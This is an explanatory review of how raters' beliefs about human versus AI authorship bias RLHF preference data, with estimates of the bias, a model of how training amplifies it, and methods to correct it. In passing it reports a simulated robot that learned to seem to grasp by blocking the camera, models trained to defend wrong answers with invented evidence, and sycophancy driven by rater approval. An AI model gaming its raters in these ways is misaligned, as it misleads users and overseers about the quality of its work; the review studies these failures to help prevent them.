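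Treiman and colleagues found no reliable difference in how people responded to AI and human partners in either of their 2023 experiments. Most earlier studies had found that people accepted more unfair offers from computers than from people, though one found the opposite. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people act more selfishly when some of the players are machines. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their online game, which showed partners only as anonymous icons, may not have provoked the emotions that a visible human partner would.

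Believing that a machine is playing and believing that it is learning could have opposite effects on the same choice. A responder may accept a low offer because a computer did not intend to insult her, or reject it because she wants the computer to learn. If a developer changed both beliefs at once, the effects could cancel out and make it seem that neither mattered. Contrary to the expected leniency, Dvorak and colleagues' participants demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person.

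### When the partner's nature is hidden

In another set of conditions, Dvorak and colleagues let players secretly delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. The other player then made a single decision without knowing whether they were playing with a person or ChatGPT. Players delegated 41% of their decisions in these conditions, and participants expected delegation to be common.

People who didn't know whether their partner was a person or ChatGPT nevertheless acted much as they did towards a person. The researchers combined the decisions into an index on which higher values generally meant more generous or cooperative play. In the conditions where ChatGPT took over at random, people scored 0.69 towards a person, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards an unknown partner. They would have scored about 0.67 towards the unknown partner if they had averaged the other two scores according to the true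 rate of delegation.

The way the questions were presented may explain part of this result. Players in the open conditions decided about a person and about ChatGPT side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Players with an unknown partner made only one decision. A fairer comparison would use separate groups, with players in each group told that they were facing a person, ChatGPT or an unknown partner, and making only one decision.

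Players also could not have learned much from the other side's choices about whether a person or ChatGPT had made them. The team showed 647 other people pairs of decisions, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. These raters beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time, and did worse than chance in the planet-naming game. When they could also read a written reason for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the planet-naming game.

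Data from games with hidden partners may therefore show mainly how people treat other people, even if many partners are machines. A developer who used such data to predict offers to an openly identified AI might expect an average of 4.81 and get 4.53.

If 30% of players privately suspected their partner was a machine and acted as if they knew it was, the average offer would be about 4.73. Researchers could not tell from the average alone whether a minority had changed its behaviour or everyone had become slightly less generous. Recording whether the partner was a person or a machine would not settle this either, because a player who mistakes a person for a machine may make that person the lower offer.

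## How a rater's bias passes into a trained system

Whether a rater's preference for human authors affects a trained system depends on who she thinks wrote each of the answers she is comparing. If she thinks machines wrote both, the bias cancels out. Otherwise, training can turn a slight preference into a large change in the system's behaviour. Researchers have recorded this effect for other biases, such as a preference for long answers, but apparently not for beliefs about who wrote an answer.

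### Putting a number on the bias

Suppose a rater's score for an answer is its quality, plus a bonus b if she believes a person produced it. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that she chooses one answer over another equals the first answer's score minus the second's.

Haverals and Martin's results are enough to estimate b, because their readers chose between the same passages under true and reversed labels. Let q be the quality lead of GPT-4's passages over Queneau's. Queneau's passages get the bonus under true labels, and GPT-4's get it under reversed labels. Readers chose GPT-4's passages 47.8% and 61.5% of the time, so

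true labels: q − b = ln(0.478 / 0.522) = −0.088

reversed labels: q + b = ln(0.615 / 0.385) = 0.468

Solving these equations gives about 0.19 for q, GPT-4's advantage in quality, and about 0.28 for b, the effect of the human label. The label therefore influenced readers' choices more than the difference in quality did. If two passages were equally good, readers would choose the one with the human label about 57% of the time.

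Without labels, the bonus should make no difference as long as readers assume the same kind of author for both passages. The quality lead alone then predicts that they would choose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, and they actually chose it 55.3% of the time. This is a weak test, because the 95% interval for the observed figure runs from 52.1% to 58.5%. Averaging the two labelled percentages would have given almost the same prediction.

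The estimate of b is also uncertain. The paper's interval for the label effect corresponds to a b between about 0.19 and 0.37. The estimate also includes the effect of Queneau's prestige. Plainer labels reduced b from about 0.72 to 0.47 for the AI judges, and the same proportional reduction would leave b at about 0.18 for people.

### Plain labels with larger effects

Human raters can show a much larger b even without a famous name. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used only the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared human texts with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model. They gave 1,800 verdicts on each kind of material under each labelling condition. The table shows how often they chose the human text and the values that follow from the same calculation.

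| Material | True labels | Swapped labels | b | No labels, calculated | No labels, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| News summaries | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 | 40.8% | 45.0% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 | 47.4% | 48.9% |

These values of b are more than twice the one from the Queneau experiment. The material was different, and people doing small paid tasks may rely more on a label that saves them effort. So a developer would have to measure b for their own task and raters rather than treat 0.28 as a general constant.

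The calculation is off by about four points for the news summaries, which is more than chance would usually produce with 1,800 verdicts. A possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues asked raters in the unlabelled condition to guess which text a person had written before choosing the better one. About 57% guessed correctly for the summaries. If a guess had the same effect as a label, 57% of raters would choose the human text at the true-label rate of 60.8%, and the rest at the swapped-label rate of 23.5%. That gives 44.7%, compared with the observed 45.0%.

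Raters' guesses about whether a person or a machine wrote a text may affect their preferences as strongly as a printed label does. This is uncertain, since raters may also have guessed that a person wrote a text because they already liked it.

### When the bias cancels

Raters are often unsure who produced an answer. Let p be how likely a rater thinks it is that a person produced it, and assume that the bonus grows in proportion to p. Then

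A's lead = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (p for A − p for B)

Only the difference between the two beliefs matters. The table shows its effect on two equally good answers when b is 0.28.

| What the rater believes | p for A | p for B | Added to A's lead | How often she chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines produced both | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| People produced both | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
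| A seems more human | 70% | 40% | 0.08 | 52% |
| A person produced A and a machine produced B | 100% | 0% | 0.28 | 57% |

The first row describes ordinary chatbot training, in which raters know that they are comparing a machine's answers. A strong prejudice against machines would then lower both scores equally. The same applies when AI models judge the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an influential prompt for AI judges, which describes both responses as the work of AI assistants and includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order and the assistants' names. Because both answers carry the same description, even the AI judges' large b should cancel.

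The bias remains when raters don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer and one answer seems more human. For example, on a customer service site where a human agent sometimes takes over from a chatbot, a customer comparing two replies may give a higher rating to the one with a joke or a typing error.

When raters compare human and machine answers with true labels, they give the bonus to text that people wrote. The reward model receives only the text, so it will reward whatever distinguishes human writing, such as the rare word pairs in Jakesch and colleagues' profiles. Training could then teach a system some real habits of human writers. If raters have to guess who wrote each answer, they give the bonus to features they wrongly associate with people, such as family stories, and training could teach the system those stereotypes instead.

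In absolute ratings, there is no second answer to cancel the bonus. If raters think a machine wrote everything, every score drops by b and the order stays the same. But a team that compares a chatbot's average rating with that of human staff will measure the bias along with any difference in quality. A constant shift can also affect training if the system controls how long a task lasts. If every step gets a slightly negative rating, the system can get a higher total by stopping early, as the agent that left its game did.

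Mistaken beliefs also do little harm if they are unrelated to the content of the answers. Suppose a rater gives the bonus of 0.28 to one answer in each pair at random. No feature of the text predicts which answer will get it, so the reward model can't learn it, and a true quality lead of 1 point would appear as about 0.98. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for random errors but doesn't correct errors that consistently favour one kind of behaviour.

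### How training enlarges a small bias

Even a reward model that learned exactly how much raters favour humanlike answers would score those answers only slightly higher. Training can have a much larger effect because it changes how often the system produces them.

In the usual method, developers reward high scores but subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The system is trained to maximise

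average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / original probability)

where the averages are over the answers the new system gives, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer's penalty grows as the system produces it more often. At the best possible balance, reward minus penalty is the same for every answer. If it weren't, the system could improve its total by giving one answer more often and another less often. The new probability of each answer is therefore proportional to

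original probability × exp(reward / β)

Among equally good answers, some have a humanlike feature that earns the bonus b. Quality affects answers with and without the feature in the same way, so training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(b / β).

With a b of 0.28 and a β of 0.1, the odds that an answer has the feature rise by a factor of about 16. If 10% of the original model's answers have the feature, its odds are 1 to 9. After training they are 16 to 9, so about 64% of answers have it, although it adds nothing to their quality. The next table repeats the calculation for other values. The 0.08 column is for the case in which one answer merely seems more human, and the 0.69 column uses the estimate from the rephrased introductions.

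| Penalty strength β | b = 0.08 | b = 0.28 | b = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 31% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 97% | almost 100% |

These figures are illustrative and depend on several assumptions:

- The feature alone is enough to give an answer the whole bonus, and every rater responds to it in the same way.
- The reward model learns the bonus accurately.
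- The feature is unrelated to quality in the original model's answers.
- Training continues until it reaches the best possible balance, whereas developers often stop earlier.

Values of β also can't be compared directly across systems, because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their rewards to a constant spread before training. Even if all the other assumptions held, the result could be anywhere from about 42% to 82%, because the Queneau estimate is uncertain. If raters know that both answers come from machines, the bonus cancels out and the share stays at 10%.

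Training amplifies real advantages in quality by the same formula, so a feature that raters are biased towards may also displace a better one. If the humanlike feature made answers worse by 0.1 points, its net advantage would still be 0.18, and training would raise it from 10% to about 40% of answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same process for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They show that whether training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the original model's answers. After a small amount of training, the system will agree more often if answers that agree with the user receive a higher average reward than answers that don't.

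The same condition applies to humanlike answers. They will become more common only if their average reward, including the bonus b and any difference in quality, is higher than that of other answers. If their quality is lower by more than b on average, they will become rarer.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and also found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. These findings support the idea that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy, though other parts of training may contribute too.

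### A robot that only seemed to grasp

In a well-known early example from robotics, Christiano and colleagues trained systems on raters' choices between video clips one or two seconds long, collecting new comparisons during training. Raters usually took three to five seconds to choose.

OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

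Raters knew they were watching a robot, but they misjudged depth. The appearance that misled them earned the reward, and a mistake about whether a machine or a person produced the behaviour could enter training the same way. New feedback can correct a reward model that predicts raters' choices badly, but more comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this problem because the choices themselves were wrong. The announcement shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't say how often it happened.

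*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which RLHF taught language models to defend incorrect answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selected to mislead. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

### Longer answers

Reward models' preference for long answers is better documented. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that longer responses appear too often among the answers raters choose, which can lead reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. The paper traces this problem from the first uses of RLHF on language models to 2026.

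Developers have not fully removed length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between answer length and reward in models that it describes as trained to have no such bias. Some of that correlation may be justified, since a longer answer can include information that a short one leaves out.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows how much training can lengthen a model's answers. A standard training method increased the average answer from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, or pieces of words. A modified method kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary for that improvement.

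A trained model that writes too much may have learned to do so from human raters, a checklist or both. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes answers growing longer in systems rewarded for meeting a checklist. Items for including something made up 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them.

Length bias, unlike bias about origin, doesn't cancel when raters know that both answers come from machines, because one answer can still be longer. It is also much easier to correct. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the reward as quality plus a fixed amount for each unit of length, the same form as the bonus for a human author. A developer can count the words and estimate that amount, but usually can't estimate the origin bonus in the same way, because the dataset doesn't record who the rater thought wrote each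 answer.

### Claims to feelings

Raters can also influence what a system says about itself. Perez and Long (2023) argue in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that RLHF can do this deliberately or by accident. Developers may reward statements that match their own views about whether AI can be conscious, or they may train a romantic chatbot to appeal to its users, who reward it for claiming to have emotions.

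This kind of bias can remain even when nobody is mistaken about origin. A user who knows she is talking to a machine may still prefer the answer "I missed you" to one in which the machine denies having feelings. Her preference concerns agency rather than origin, and it doesn't cancel out when the two answers are compared, because only one of them contains a claim to feelings.

Perez and Long argue this but report no experiment. They also note that a model may claim to be in pain simply because its original training text contains such sentences written by people. A model's claim to have feelings is therefore not enough to show that raters rewarded it.

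Recent models tend to make the opposite claim. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness and subjective experience. The models consistently denied being sentient but attributed consciousness to people. Kaiser and Enderby also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect what they "believed", and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

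These results don't show where the denials came from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a much larger study, with 4,595 conversations and 115 models, that aimed to measure how far developers train models to deny or hedge about their own experience. It also describes research that attributes part of how models present themselves to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. But post-training also includes other methods, such as imitating written examples, so raters' preferences may not be responsible. If they are, these models are an example of feedback making a system seem less human.

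To keep feedback from influencing what a system says about its own consciousness or feelings, Perez and Long suggest leaving such statements out of the reward. A program would detect them, and developers would discard the training examples that contain them. Developers could still reward accurate statements about related facts, such as what surveys of philosophers have found.

### Raters who prefer less humanlike text

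In existing preference data, raters often favour the answer that seems less human, contrary to the calculation's assumption that seeming human earns a bonus. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) examines the tone of chosen and rejected answers in five large datasets. Its measure, HumT, uses a language model to compare how likely a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said". A greeting scores high and computer code scores low. The scores agreed reasonably well with four annotators' judgements of tone.

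In all five datasets, the preferred answers were less humanlike on average. The largest difference was only about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset with many questions about values and politics. For greetings, people preferred slightly more humanlike answers, though that difference could be due to chance.

Differences in quality may explain part of the overall pattern. Many of the pairs compare different models, and a weaker model may make odd claims about itself more often. In one pair, the rejected answer to "how old are you?" was that the model was 30 years old, and the preferred answer was that it was an AI without a physical form. A rater could choose the second answer because it was true, regardless of its tone.

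Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of tone by training a single model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less humanlike answer. They compared it with the original model on 500 prompts where the trained model's answers were clearly less humanlike. Raters preferred the trained model's answers in 40% of cases and the original's in 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that reducing the humanlike tone did little harm, but it doesn't show that people preferred the result.

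A control model provides more direct evidence about training. The team trained it on 500 preference pairs chosen at random, without regard to tone, and it also became less humanlike than the original. Ordinary feedback had changed the system's tone, but in the opposite direction from the 64% example.

Some tests of reward models favour humanlike text much more than these users did. In the chat section of RewardBench, a common test, the correct choices are more humanlike than the rejected ones, and this section makes up a quarter of the overall score. In one of its sets of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A developer who chooses a reward model by its overall score may therefore be selecting for a humanlike tone in chat and against it in mathematics.

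*HumT DumT* measures reactions to tone, not beliefs about origin, so its results don't contradict the label experiments. When people compare answers that they know come from AI models, a preference for human authors should not affect the comparison, leaving only what they think of the tone. Some of them may dislike a humanlike tone because they know a machine produced it, though they might welcome the same words from a person. One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", and explained that AI systems do not feel things.

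If so, adding a fixed bonus to quality is too simple, because a sentence's value depends partly on who the rater thinks wrote it. Rubin and colleagues' results on empathy also suggest this, since the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling. The calculation is then most relevant where users may believe a person is replying, and is a poor guide to an openly identified chatbot.

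### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that changed raters' beliefs about whether an output came from a person or a machine and then trained a system on their feedback, though one could easily be missed in such a large literature. Zhu and colleagues warn that RLHF could pass a preference for seemingly human text on to AI systems, but they did not train a system to test this. Jakesch and colleagues only filtered a generator's output.

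*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) may have the nearest design, though it is not about origin. One group of participants learned to judge short sequences of moves in a simple grid world by the reward collected in each sequence. Another group learned to judge them by regret, a measure of how far the moves fell short of the best available ones. The researchers then fitted reward functions to each group's preferences. This design could be adapted to beliefs about origin by changing what raters are told about who produced each answer.

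For example, researchers could tell one group of raters that machines wrote both answers in every pair, and tell another group that a person wrote the more humanlike one. They would fit a reward model to each group's choices and use each model to train a copy of the same system. New raters who knew nothing about the labels could then judge the quality of both systems' answers, while the researchers counted humanlike features.

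If b were 0.28, about 400 independent verdicts on equally good pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias in the raters' choices. Testing whether the bias reached the trained systems would take more work, because two training runs can differ by chance, so each condition would need several runs.

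## Collecting feedback so that beliefs about origin matter less

When a rater compares two answers, developers can try to ensure that the rater holds the same belief about who wrote each one, so that any preference for human authors cancels out. Alternatively, they can let the beliefs differ and correct the verdicts afterwards. The first method is simpler but rarely works completely, while the second requires information that ordinary preference data doesn't contain.

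### Hiding the source

Raters can still guess whether a person or a machine wrote an unlabelled text. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical and humanities experts judged pairs of unlabelled texts and identified the authorship correctly in 48 of 69 rounds, or 70%. If such raters gave the bonus of 0.28 from the Queneau experiment to whichever text they thought a person had written, they would choose the human text over an equally good AI text about 53% of the time, compared with 57% under true labels, so hiding the labels would remove only about 60% of the bias.

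A cover story can make raters believe that everything came from the same kind of author. *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026) used one to test GPT-5. People with this disorder are distressed by flaws in their appearance that others barely notice, and therapists treat them by having them face a graded list of situations. Three psychologists rated 72 lists by GPT-5 and 18 by specialists, believing that trainees had written them all. If they accepted the story, any bonus for human authors applied to every list and didn't affect the comparison. They rated the two sources about equally, except that they judged the specialists' lists slightly better at covering the range of difficulty.

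The team then told the raters that AI had written some of the lists and showed them 18 pairs. The raters picked out the AI list in only 17 of 54 attempts, mostly because one rater was often wrong. The AI list was always at the top of the screen, so a habit of choosing the lower list could have affected the result. In the team's earlier study of GPT-4 and obsessive-compulsive disorder, raters had identified the AI lists 67% to 94% of the time. If those raters had suspected that AI was involved, hiding the source would have given much weaker protection.

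Telling raters a cover story deceives them, and contractors hired by an AI company probably wouldn't believe that trainees wrote the answers. When machines produced all the answers, the developer can tell raters so.

Guesses close to chance don't prove that blinding has worked. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, showed 830 people replies to couples' problems, written by therapists or by ChatGPT. Participants were right about 56.1% of the replies from one source and 51.2% from the other, a d′ of about 0.18. Jakesch and colleagues' readers were also close to chance, yet they shared impressions that a program could exploit. A developer therefore needs to know both how often raters are right and whether they suspect the same answers.

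*Confidence without consensus* describes a suitable way to record raters' beliefs about origin. Eight urologists read the same 60 research abstracts. For each abstract, they chose "human", "AI" or "unsure", gave their confidence, and then rated the abstract's quality and credibility. Asking about origin first may make raters think about it when they score, so it would be safer to collect the scores first or get the guesses from other people.

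### Matching the presentation

Raters can't tell a machine from a person by a feature that is the same in every answer. Jonathan and colleagues asked both GPT-5 and the specialists for exactly ten items. The avatar study showed every movement on the same body, and the Finnish Turing test used answers of matched length. A delay before each reply can also hide how fast a machine writes.

Matching mainly prevents false beliefs about origin, but it also stops raters from rewarding presentation. To keep replies realistic, Hatch and colleagues did not control their length. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies higher, and the team suggests that differences in sentiment and in the kinds of words may explain this. Such a comparison makes it hard to know how much of the advantage came from better advice.

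Matching how replies are presented can remove useful differences. A longer reply may contain a suggestion that helps the couple, and cutting it to match a therapist's reply would remove part of what users would receive. Developers may therefore need a matched comparison to study the advice and an unmatched one to study the product. Matching also covers only the cues developers think of, so replies of equal length can still differ in wording.

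### Asking about what raters can check

Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback. More specific questions can avoid relying on raters' theories about machines. In work by Jakesch and colleagues, a simple rule based on reports of nonsense and repetition identified origin better than direct guesses did. Specific questions can also reveal qualities that an overall verdict hides. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites research in which both human and AI preferences underweighted factual accuracy and overweighted surface cues.

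Specific questions don't always produce reliable ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, examined ratings of news summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.47 for overall quality and only 0.31 for coherence. Asking about specific qualities also doesn't stop labels from affecting ratings. Readers rated poems labelled as AI work lower on 13 of 14 qualities.

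Questions work best when they are about something raters can point to in the answer. At least 95% of the ratings in Jonathan and colleagues' study were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish the exercise lists. But 30 of the raters' 43 comments said that exercises were too hard or too easy for the patient, and these comments were disproportionately about GPT-5's lists. Asking directly whether each exercise suited the patient might have revealed this difference in the scores.

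### Training and selecting raters

Czech readers got better at recognising AI text when they received feedback on their guesses, and some experienced readers recognised almost all of it. This skill reduces false beliefs about origin, but it can make a biased comparison worse. A rater who gives higher scores to text she believes is human will raise the score of either text at random if she can't tell them apart. If training teaches her to recognise the human text every time, she will raise only its score, as she would if the texts were labelled.

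The skill also depends on cues that can change from one model to the next, as the uneven results of one expert in Russell and colleagues' study showed. Retraining raters for each new model would help only after someone had found which cues still worked.

Training raters to apply the same standard of quality is usually more useful. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that educational testing companies train and calibrate large pools of raters, and cite research that found few large differences in how severely those raters score. AI developers often hire crowdworkers or temporary specialists instead. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for further training. This rule would flag some raters even in an excellent pool, and it would miss a bias that all the raters shared.

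### Correcting for a severe rater

A rater's general severity is the easiest bias to subtract. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored teams' creative proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Every rater scored every submission, so these differences cancelled out in comparisons between teams.

Differences in how strictly reviewers score don't cancel out when the reviewers change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined partway through and scored about half of each later batch, which would have lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent had stayed the same. After correcting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations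 between March and August.

The correction works only if reviewers' severity stays constant, the harder interviews don't systematically go to one reviewer, and the reviewers overlap enough for their scores to be linked. Even then, subtracting one number for each reviewer could lead the firm to repair the wrong fault if, for example, someone is strict about interruptions but lenient about sound quality.

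Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a more detailed correction, the many-facet Rasch model. If P_k is the chance that a rater gives a score of k, then

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

The threshold shows how readily that rater moves up to score k. Fitting the model estimates each summary's quality and each rater's severity, and identifies raters who cluster their scores in the middle of the scale.

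The team corrected for differences in severity among 15 raters who scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and several models. The ranking of the sources changed, and a model trained on human feedback moved up. But that model had already overtaken one competitor in an analysis that didn't correct for raters, so differences in severity don't explain the whole change.

According to the paper, some raters may be harsher towards machine output, which can look like a difference in quality. Ordinary severity correction can't remove this harshness if all the raters share it, because the method finds severe raters by comparing them with others.

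### Estimating a shared bias from reference items

A developer can estimate a shared bias from items whose quality is already known. Suppose a developer has pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a machine, that independent checks have shown to be equally good. Raters see true labels and choose the human answer in 60% of 1,000 verdicts. These numbers are invented, as are those that follow. In the Bradley-Terry model, the bonus for a human author is

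b = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

The same raters then compare replies from customer service staff with a chatbot's, again with true labels, and choose the staff's replies 55% of the time. The staff's apparent lead is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Subtracting the bonus gives

corrected lead = 0.20 − 0.41 = −0.21

Without the bias, the raters would therefore have chosen the staff's replies only about 45% of the time, so the correction reverses the result. Given random variation in the 1,000 reference verdicts, the corrected figure could be from about 42% to 48%. With only 200 reference verdicts, it could be from 38% to 52%, and the developer could no longer tell which replies were better. Random variation in the 55% figure would widen both ranges.

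The reference items also have to resemble the real task. Programming answers are easy to check, but raters may give a human programmer a different bonus than they give the human author of a condolence letter. Swapping the labels on the real answers avoids this problem, because it gives b without anyone having to know how good the answers are, but it means showing raters false labels.

To correct a reward model for raters' beliefs about origin, a developer could record who raters thought wrote each answer, include that belief when fitting the model, and leave it out when scoring new answers. This could also remove some of the effect of real quality. Readers of poems seemed to assume that the ones they liked were written by people, so higher ratings for answers thought to be human may partly reflect how good those answers are.

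### Tracing labels that mislead the reward model

Influence functions help developers find individual verdicts that may have taught a reward model something unwanted. The method needs a small reference set of trusted preferences. It estimates how the reward model's error on that set would change if one training verdict counted slightly more, without retraining the model each time:

influence = −(gradient of the reference error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the verdict's error)

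Each gradient shows how an error changes as the model's internal numbers change, and H measures how sharply the training error curves around its minimum. A positive influence means that giving the verdict more weight would increase the error on the reference set.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 15,000 comparisons of answers by AI assistants. They reversed 6.56% of the verdicts to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. They then checked whether the reversed verdicts had higher influence scores than the others.

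A randomly chosen reversed verdict scored higher than a randomly chosen original one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods reached about 60%. Even 80% leaves many false alarms when biased verdicts are rare. If both sets of scores followed equally wide bell curves, catching four-fifths of the verdicts reversed for length would require flagging about 5,900 verdicts, only about 790 of them reversed.

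The verdicts at the top of the list are more useful. Min and colleagues also applied the length test to the original data, and people reviewed the 100 most suspicious verdicts. The reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random 100. Automatically reversing all 100 would have corrected 47 mistakes but introduced 38, so a developer would do better to have someone review them.

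As few as 50 reference comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With references from another dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. A developer looking for bias about origin would need examples in which the better answer seems less human. Min and colleagues did not test this. Sycophancy is probably a closer comparison than length, since seeming human also depends on context and can't be counted like words.

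They also simulated a non-expert who used influence scores to bring his priorities closer to an expert's. His agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, but the simulation did not test whether real raters would understand the scores or change their habits.

### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

Raters rewarded OpenAI's simulated robot hand for grasping an object when it had only moved in front of the camera and seemed to grasp it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the reward to the behaviour the rater believed she saw. The robot would then learn that grasping is good instead of learning to put its hand in front of the camera.

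Their theory treats feedback as a sum over features. Each feature has a value to the rater and a strength she believes it has. If developers know her beliefs, they can solve for the values and apply them to what really happened. In this invented example, a rater cares about how useful a reply is and whether a person wrote it.

| Reply | Usefulness | Belief that a person wrote it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
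| A | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 100% | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0% | 4 |

Replies A and B alone aren't enough to work out what the rater values. She might give 2 points for each unit of usefulness and 1 for a human author, or 1 point for each unit and 3 for a human author. Reply C rules out the second possibility. If a machine wrote B, B's corrected score is 4, because she added a point in the belief that a person wrote it.

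This removes the false belief without overruling the rater's preference for human authors, which may be reasonable for a letter of condolence. But it works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when those beliefs cover the combinations of features that can occur. They accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to approximate them. The work is theoretical and includes no test with raters.

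### When choices alone can't reveal a bias

More data doesn't always separate a bias from a preference. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Observation to Intervention* for a setting where a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed at unknown rates, and an observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. She then sees success rates of 90% and 70%. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded at those rates would behave the same way, provided that both users start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can then do better than guessing which user is biased, however many choices it examines. An observer who also saw the real results could tell the two users apart, and reference items provide this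 kind of information.

An observer can intervene to detect a bias that depends on what the user already believes. Someone with confirmation bias discounts a failure more heavily the more she expects success. If the observer makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up but a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to distinguish the two reliably.

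Intervention doesn't always reveal a user's bias. If a fixed bias only makes her overlook some successes, forcing failures reveals nothing about it, because she still sees every failure correctly. The paper leaves open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias, and which interventions can reveal a fixed bias that makes a user mistake failures for successes.

These proofs don't cover beliefs about origin, but a similar problem arises there. A rater who always prefers warm replies may value warmth itself or may take it as a sign of a human author. If warmth and that belief always occur together, observing more of her choices won't reveal which one she is responding to. Labelling the same reply as human in one trial and AI in another can help separate them, because the label changes her belief but not the warmth of the reply.

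Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 forced failures would frustrate real users, and say tests should use consenting participants and low-stakes tasks. A developer who uses false origin labels should take the same precautions.

### Replacing people with AI judges

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view that people can't supervise sufficiently powerful systems without help from AI. But AI judges make errors too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the most severe and most lenient of 12 AI judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale for exam essays. On another set of essays, the judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, point out that AI judges' errors can be systematic,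 so more verdicts from the same judge may not average them out.

Labels also swayed AI judges more than they swayed people in the Queneau experiment. However, the same model can judge a pair under both true and reversed labels without remembering its first verdict. Averaged across the two sets of labels, the 13 models chose GPT-4's passages 47.0% of the time, close to the 49.4% without labels. Leaving out the labels is simpler, but swapping them also shows which verdicts depend on them.

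Hiding labels may not fully blind an AI judge either. Claude Opus 4.6 could usually pick out the human in transcripts from a Turing test, so a similar judge might recognise a machine's style and rate the text lower.

### Giving machines a recognisable style

Developers could keep collecting feedback as they do now and make people's guesses about origin more accurate by giving their systems the "AI accent" that Jakesch and colleagues proposed.

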